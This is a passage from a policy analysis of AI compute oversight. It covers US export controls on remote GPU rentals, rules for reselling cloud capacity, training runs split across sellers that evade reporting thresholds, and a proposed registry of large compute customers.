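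A list made before the sale will go out of date if the Chinese buyer finds new customers or those customers sublet. But it gives BIS some names to compare with later records. BIS could usefully require the same list, with updates, from any data centre that gets a licence under the November rule.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip sends none of these to the customer, as BIS's guidance used to say. Critics can therefore argue that the new rule regulates a service, and that only Congress can extend the law to services.

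BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand the 2018 law to cover foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Like the Cloud Security Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support for the bill that BIS thought it needed new authority.

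That history counts against BIS but isn't decisive, because an agency can support a bill to remove doubt about a power it already claims. The rule also formally applies to the hardware, since the supplier or operator needs a licence for the chips, and BIS has long been able to refuse an export because of how the buyer will use it. Its authority over new shipments to a data centre with Chinese customers therefore looks fairly strong.

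BIS's authority is less certain for chips that are already installed. If the Japanese operator replaces a Dutch customer with one from Shanghai, the chips stay in the same racks and the operator still owns them. BIS relies on the idea that a change of end use counts as a transfer, even if nothing moves. The regulations do define transfers within a country to include changes in end use or end user, but a court might doubt that a chip's "end use" changes every time somebody else rents it. A ruling against BIS on this point would affect most resales, because they involve chips that an operator installed for another customer.

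### Were these rentals already illegal?

BIS also maintains that its 2023 restriction already covered some rentals. It considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company is the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total computing power. BIS says companies that violated this restriction should report themselves.

The older control and the new one apply to different arrangements:

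| Arrangement | More than 50% of the data centre? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company rents 600 of 1,000 H100s | Yes | No (9.5 million) |
| Chinese company rents 3,250 of 20,000 H100s | No | Yes (51 million) |
| Chinese company rents 3,250 of 4,000 H100s | Yes | Yes (51 million) |

A small data centre can therefore need a licence under BIS's reading of the older control even if it stays below the new threshold. A company that supplied chips for the first or third arrangement in 2024 may also have broken the law without realising it.

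BIS's reading is most convincing when an operator builds a data centre for one Chinese company and buys chips to meet its order, because the company then gets nearly everything it would have gained by buying the chips itself. The reading is harder to accept when an operator bought chips for general use and later found that one Chinese customer was using 55% of them.

The May 2025 warning also counts against BIS. If renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company already required a licence, BIS would have had good reason to say so then, but it warned only about weapons and military intelligence. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (Wise, 2026) describes further guidance from 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement remained in force after the retreat from the Diffusion Rule. The dispute, however, is over whether that requirement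 covered rentals.

National Law Review ridicules the suggestion that the ban had always been in force. It would be unfair to punish companies that relied on BIS's published advice for rentals that the advice appeared to allow. BIS could still ask them to disclose those rentals in return for a promise not to impose penalties. It would then learn which Chinese companies had rented large blocks of chips since 2023, and through whom. Operators have little reason to volunteer this information while disclosing it might lead to a fine.

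## What each rule lets an overseer see, and whether to allow resale

It matters more to an overseer whom the new user must sign a contract with than whether the rule permits resale. For example, US gas pipeline operators must allow resale, but they keep a better record of who holds resold capacity than AWS, which bans most resale. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Who may obtain capacity? | May they pass it on? | Who identifies the end user? | Who adds up use across sellers? | Who can refuse or stop service? |
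|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's terms | Customers AWS accepts | Mostly not for payment, except Reserved Instances on Amazon's marketplace | AWS, if the user has its own account | Nobody | AWS |
| SF Compute | Approved customers who pay in advance or by card | Yes, on the marketplace | SF Compute, unless the buyer sublets elsewhere | SF Compute, within its own marketplace | SF Compute |
| US gas pipelines | Any shipper that meets the published conditions | Yes, by right | The pipeline names the shipper, but not whoever burns the gas | Nobody routinely, though public postings would allow it for resold capacity | The pipeline, on limited grounds |
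| Utility-style proposals | All customers, or all "similarly situated" ones | Not addressed | The provider, for foreign customers, under Ramzanali's bill | Nobody | The provider, on limited grounds |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | Any customer whose identity the seller can verify | Yes, but foreign resellers need their own identity checks | The user's immediate seller, if the user is foreign | Nobody | The provider, and in some cases Commerce |
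| Remote-access rule | Most companies freely, and those from restricted countries up to 12 million TPP | Yes, unless a restricted company then exceeds the limit | The data centre operator | The operator, across its linked sites | BIS, by refusing a licence, and the operator |

In most of these cases, whoever opens a user's account knows who the user is. The record of who is using the compute therefore stays accurate after a resale that creates a new account or contract, but not after a sublet.

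Commerce's 2024 proposal is the exception. It would have required each seller in a resale chain to identify its own foreign customers, so the names would have been spread across many companies' records.

Somebody also has to look at the records. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cites Shenzhen University, which used H100s and older Nvidia chips remotely through AWS. This came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. AWS may have had records that pointed to the university, but the essay notes that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government.

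The column on adding up use is almost empty because the companies and agencies involved had little reason to calculate totals. AWS bills only for its own machines, so it doesn't need to know what a customer uses at Google. FERC wanted fair access to pipelines, not a total for each shipper. The remote-access rule comes closest because it counts across linked data centres.

A provider that must serve every customer tends to have less power to turn one away, as with gas pipelines and the utility-style proposals. SF Compute has no such duty, and its terms let it cut off a customer without notice if a government authority asks. That is convenient for an overseer, but a customer cut off by mistake could lose weeks of work before anyone heard its complaint.

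### A missed run and a false report

Suppose a developer needs 3,300 H100s for 90 days and can't find a seller with that many to spare. It rents 1,100 from each of three sellers. At 40% utilisation, each seller's machines perform

1,100 × 2,160 × 1.42 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the developer uses all the machines to train one model, the run totals about 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each seller has an accurate record of a third of that compute.

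The developer has done nothing wrong by renting this way, but it must still notify the European Commission if it plans to sell the model in Europe. If providers had to report only customers who use more than 10²⁵ operations, none of the three would file a report, and the Commission would have nothing to compare with the developer's notification. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also record the rate of computation. That would help if the developer used the sellers one after another, but here it uses all three at the same time, so each sees only a third of the rate.

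A lower reporting threshold would catch this run. If providers had to report every customer that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, all three would file a report. However, a customer could reach that threshold by renting only about 325 H100s for the 90 days, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so providers would also report many companies that were nowhere near training a large model.

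The remote-access rule already has a low threshold. The 1,100 H100s total 17.4 million TPP. If the developer had a parent company in Shanghai and the machines were outside the United States, each seller would exceed the threshold on its own.

The run would be hard to stop even after somebody noticed it. If one seller refused to supply the developer, the other two would still provide 2,200 chips, and the developer could finish in 135 days instead of 90.

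Resale can also make a company appear to do far more computing than it does. For example, a second company might reserve 4,000 H100s for 90 days, keep 1,000 and sublet the other 3,000.

| | H100s | Computing in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider's records suggest the company used | 4,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What the company used | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| What its subtenant used | 3,000 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

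A provider that reported every customer above 10²⁵ would report this company, even though it did only a quarter of the recorded computing, and would not report the subtenant. The false report might still be useful, because the company could clear itself by saying who had the other 3,000 chips. A missed report is worse because nobody would have a reason to ask who used the chips.

The subtenant's own total is just below the EU threshold. If it rented another 300 H100s from a different provider for the same model, it would cross the threshold, but that provider, the only one that knew its name, would list it as a customer with 300 chips.

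Collecting more reports could lead a regulator to count the same chips twice. If the provider reported 4,000 chips and the company reported its subtenant's 3,000, a regulator who simply added the two figures would count 7,000. To correct the records, the regulator needs to know that the subtenant's 3,000 chips were among the provider's 4,000, and on which dates the subtenant had them.

### Five possible rules

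A regulator could ban resale, leave it unrestricted, allow only transfers, require resale to go through registered venues, or require the seller of a large block to tell the provider who the end user is. Nobody has compared these rules in practice, so the ratings below rely on the six cases and a good deal of judgement.

| Rule | Idle capacity | Small developers' access | Incumbents' power | Privacy | Compliance cost | Visibility of large runs |
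|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Highest | Worst | Strengthens providers | Good | Low | Good if everyone obeys, otherwise poor |
| Free resale | Lowest | Best, unless dealers hoard | Weakens providers | Good | Lowest | Poor |
| Transfer only | Lower for large, long blocks | Better | Providers can still obstruct sales | Provider learns the buyer's name | Moderate | Good within each provider |
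| Registered venues | Lower, especially for spare hours | Better, especially for small blocks | Shifts power to venues | Venue sees every order | High for venues, low for users | Good within each venue |
| Identity passed on above a size threshold | Nearly as low as under free resale | Nearly as good as under free resale | Weakens providers, but may inform them about rivals | Worse for large buyers only | Moderate, and only on large deals | Good if sellers comply |

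### A ban

Under a ban, the company with 3,000 spare H100s would have to find its own work for them or leave 6.5 million GPU-hours unused, worth $13 million at $2 each. It would probably reserve fewer next time, and other customers could then reserve those machines from the start, so a ban might waste less than the first surplus suggests. But nobody can predict demand perfectly, so some capacity would always go unused.

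Under a resale ban, a small developer that wanted 50 of the spare chips would have to go to a provider. Providers have a reason to favour a ban, because they would face no competition from their own customers. A ban may also appeal to a regulator, because every reservation should then have only one user.

As with Amazon's terms, a ban gives both sides of a forbidden sublet a reason to hide it. Similarly, Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that leaving Chinese companies' use of American clouds unregulated gives the US government a way to learn what those companies are doing. The Shenzhen University case suggests that officials weren't making much use of it. Still, an investigator has a better chance of tracing a customer that rents openly than one that has to rent in secret.

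### Free resale

If resale were unrestricted, the company could sublet its 3,000 chips in one block or in lots of 50, and its buyers could sublet them again. This would probably leave the fewest machines idle. The main danger for small developers is that dealers would reserve scarce machines just to resell them at a higher price.

Dealers and companies with surplus machines would favour free resale. So would buyers who wanted to keep their plans secret, because neither the provider nor the government would learn their names.

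People who doubt that anyone can oversee compute at all might also object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposals for monitoring AI chips, discusses Mueller's position, the most sceptical it found. He regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and argues that governing it would require total control over all such infrastructure worldwide. That is a strong argument against trying to control all computing, but a much weaker one against asking for the name of a company that rents 3,000 GPUs in a data centre for $13 million.

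### Transfer only

If the law allowed only transfers, every buyer would become the provider's customer, as on a gas pipeline or Amazon's marketplace for Reserved Instances.

The provider may have to check the buyer and open a new account, which can delay a transfer. Transfers therefore suit a block of 3,000 chips with two months left better than four machines for a weekend. A small developer that already had an account could avoid most of the delay.

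The biggest problem with this rule is that the provider could obstruct sales. If it owned an AI developer, it could take weeks to approve one of that developer's rivals, or use what it learned from the application to sell its own machines to the rival instead. The law would need a deadline for approving buyers and a short list of grounds for refusing them. It would also have to stop buyers from subletting, or the provider's new customer might be a dealer.

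Providers would prefer this to free resale because they would keep control over who used their machines. BIS should like it too, since the checks it already expects from overseas data centres would apply to the new user. Some sellers would object to giving up their contract, but a cloud rule could let them keep the right to recall the capacity, as gas shippers can when they release theirs.

### Registered venues

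A registered venue would have to verify its users, keep its records for a fixed period and let a regulator inspect them. SF Compute does some of this voluntarily. It advertises "supercomputers you can sublease" and names MIT and Nous Research, a start-up that develops AI models, among its partners. A partner isn't necessarily a customer, but the list suggests that such a market can interest organisations much smaller than Google.

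Small developers would probably gain the most from such venues, because they could buy a single machine for a few hours at a visible price. An order book works less well for large blocks, but the venue could still record deals that companies had already made privately, much as a gas pipeline posts a release of capacity to a buyer the seller has found.

Registration could also make the venues too powerful. Buyers and sellers prefer the venue with the most offers, so one or two might dominate, and the cost of registering would discourage new ones.

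A venue's operator also sees which customers are short of machines, and when. SF Compute says it built its research service, givemeanode, as a market maker (a trader that regularly offers both to buy and to sell) on its own marketplace. There is no evidence that givemeanode uses other customers' private orders, but a registration rule should forbid any venue's trading business from doing so.

Established venues would favour this rule if they could afford the paperwork and their smaller competitors couldn't. Futures exchanges would also have reason to support it, because a complete record of sales would give them better prices for settling their contracts.

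### Telling the provider who the end user is

The fifth rule would allow any form of resale. Before handing over a block of machines above a certain size, the seller would have to tell the provider who the end user was, how many chips they would get and for how long. If the buyer resold the machines, it would have to send the same details back up the chain. Small deals with the same buyer would be added together toward the size threshold.

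One possible reporting threshold is 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s, which overseas operators already have to watch for because of the remote-access rule. The 3,000-chip sublet would be well above it, and a start-up subletting 50 chips would have nothing to report.

Transfers would satisfy this rule automatically if the buyer was the end user, and a venue could satisfy it by passing the buyer's name to the data centre. The rule could therefore be a minimum standard for every kind of resale, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide which kind was best.

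Identity checks reduce privacy less than they may seem to. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that they don't show the government what customers do in private, and compares them to the checks banks already carry out. Identity checks don't reveal customers' code or data, but a provider could infer from a name, a number of chips and a start date that a competitor was about to train a large model.

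One remedy would be to let only the provider's compliance staff see the details. Alternatively, the seller could send the name to a regulator and give the provider a receipt. The receipt wouldn't be enough outside the United States, because the operator there has to find out for itself whether a user belongs to a company from a restricted country.

Companies with spare machines would probably accept this rule if the alternative were a ban. Dealers would resist it, because a provider that knew their customers could approach those customers directly. A dishonest seller could give a false name for its customer. Providers could check the name against logins and network addresses, but the heaviest penalty should fall on the seller, because it knows who the customer is.

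This rule looks like the best of the five for large blocks. A ban would produce simpler records if everyone obeyed it, but it would leave more machines idle and make small developers more dependent on a few providers. The rule's main weakness is that it relies on sellers to report. A transfer-only rule is stronger in that respect and would be a sensible fallback if sellers often failed to report.

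### Why single-seller records are becoming less useful

Even if every seller reported honestly, the developer with 1,100 chips at each of three sellers would still appear in three separate records, and someone would have to add up the chips across them.

Some leading developers already train models across several data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explained that it is hard to get enough electricity in one place, so a company that spreads out its training isn't necessarily hiding anything. But spreading out training weakens any threshold that counts each seller's compute separately. The three researchers concluded that deliberate splitting would be hard to detect unless providers shared information, though they were unsure how often anyone would try it. They also concluded that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

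*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic. It calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", and warns that within a decade authorities could become unable to detect such training physically.

This is a reason to add up records across sellers. Kryś and colleagues point out that spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the computing it needs, and they expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead. A developer's total use can therefore remain informative even when its use at each site looks ordinary.

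### Who should add up the totals?

The developer can most easily count the machines used to train a model, because it knows everything it has rented and which machines worked on which model, and it doesn't have to share confidential data with anyone. European and Californian law already rely on the developer for this reason, but they don't provide an independent count to compare with its own.

An easy improvement would be to make developers list their compute sellers when they notify a regulator. The regulator could then ask those sellers for their own figures. This would catch careless mistakes and make lying riskier, but a dishonest developer could leave a seller off the list.

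Providers could also pool their records by reporting large workloads to one another or to a central body, as Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. "Compute structuring" means splitting up work to avoid regulation, much as people split bank deposits to avoid a report. To protect privacy, the reports would use customer identifiers instead of legal names. Seferis and Fist argue that providers already collect most of the necessary data and that the main difficulty is getting governments to agree on a procedure. They add that providers might start sharing voluntarily.

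The identifiers would protect customers less than they seem to. Very few companies rent 30,000 GPUs at once, so a rival provider could often guess which one it was. Every provider would also have to use the same identifier for the same customer, so someone would need to keep a list of the real names and check who owned each company. If a customer sublet its compute without reporting it, the identifier would identify the wrong company.

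The proposal also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That is plausible for the largest runs, but many more companies can supply enough chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A voluntary agreement among ten large clouds would not cover a developer that used smaller ones.

Direct sharing between providers could also reduce competition. If AWS, Microsoft and Google regularly told one another how much each customer was buying, they could use the information to set prices or avoid competing for the same business. Heim and colleagues expected oversight through cloud providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would involve so few customers. A central body would still be safer than direct sharing, because each provider would see only its own reports.

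A venue already records each buyer's purchases from many sellers, but most large developers would probably also rent elsewhere. Venues could therefore report part of a developer's total compute, but shouldn't be responsible for all of it.

### What a public registry would need

The best candidate is a registry run by a public body. It should be public only in that sense, because publishing its contents would reveal developers' plans. Each provider would report its large customers when they reserved machines and again when anything changed. A report would contain:

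- the customer's legal name and ultimate owner
- the type and number of chips, with the start and end dates
- any resale, with the new user's name and number of chips
- for the largest blocks, a short declaration of purpose

The registry would convert the chips and dates into FLOP, subtract any capacity a customer had resold, and add up what was left for each ultimate owner. It wouldn't need code, training data, model designs or prices.

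In the first example, the overseer would find that one developer had rented 3,300 H100s for the same 90 days, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP. It could then ask whether the developer was training one large model or several small ones. In the second example, it would count 1,000 chips for the company and 3,000 for its subtenant, plus any chips the subtenant had rented from other providers.

For this to work, providers would have to report blocks well below 3,250 H100s. The threshold of 758 would cover all three 1,100-chip blocks but not the subtenant's extra 300 chips, so the registry might also need the power to ask providers about smaller purchases by a customer already close to the limit.

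The registry would also have to decide how far back to count compute use. A longer period would catch slower training runs, but a company that used 1,000 H100s for a year just to answer customers' questions would also reach about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The registry should ask such a company how it used the compute before accusing it of anything.

Some existing proposals would collect less. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* suggests that the US Commerce Department collect twice-yearly figures from cloud companies on how much compute customers in each region have contracted. These regional totals could show a sudden rise while revealing little about any one customer. But a 90-day training run could begin and end between two reports, and the totals wouldn't identify the developer.

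Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A registry could compare such supply figures with the number of chips providers report renting out. If a data centre had imported 10,000 GPUs but reported customers for only 4,000, an inspector could ask about the rest.

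Companies that own their machines should report too, because otherwise the largest developers could avoid the registry by training in-house. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that large technology companies might keep similar records of their internal use.

Overseers could use electricity consumption to help decide which owners to include. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Assuming, for illustration, that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 10 megawatts would power about 7,000 chips. Fewer chips than that could complete a 10²⁵ run in 90 days, so a 10-megawatt limit would be too high to catch every data centre capable of one.

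### Objections to a registry

Ramzanali's bill would drop the training reports that Commerce proposed in 2024. Ramzanali cites civil society groups that thought those reports didn't reflect proven risks and would be impractical to administer. A registry of chips and dates would be easier to run, because providers wouldn't have to work out which model a customer was training or how dangerous it might be.

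The objection about risk is harder to answer. A large computing total doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and Anthropic's 2026 figures show that developers can reach the frontier with less computing than many people assumed. Officials could use the registry only to decide where to ask questions. That seems worth the burden if reports cover a small number of large customers, but the case would weaken as a lower threshold brought in more ordinary companies.

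A registry would also be a target for spies and competitors, because it would show who was about to train a large model and where. Its operator would need strong security and strict limits on who could search it. The operator could delete records after a few years, though an investigator might want them if a model caused harm later.

The most serious limitation is that a national registry covers only the sellers within its reach. If the developer in the first example rented its three blocks in the United States, Japan and Malaysia, three national registries would each record 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the original mistake would recur. Heim and colleagues thought that oversight through cloud providers would depend on many countries adopting it, partly because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

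The United States could cover some of that gap alone, since its export controls apply to Nvidia's chips abroad. BIS could ask overseas data centres to report large blocks and resales. It is accepting comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so Congress or another agency would have to require the same reports from them.
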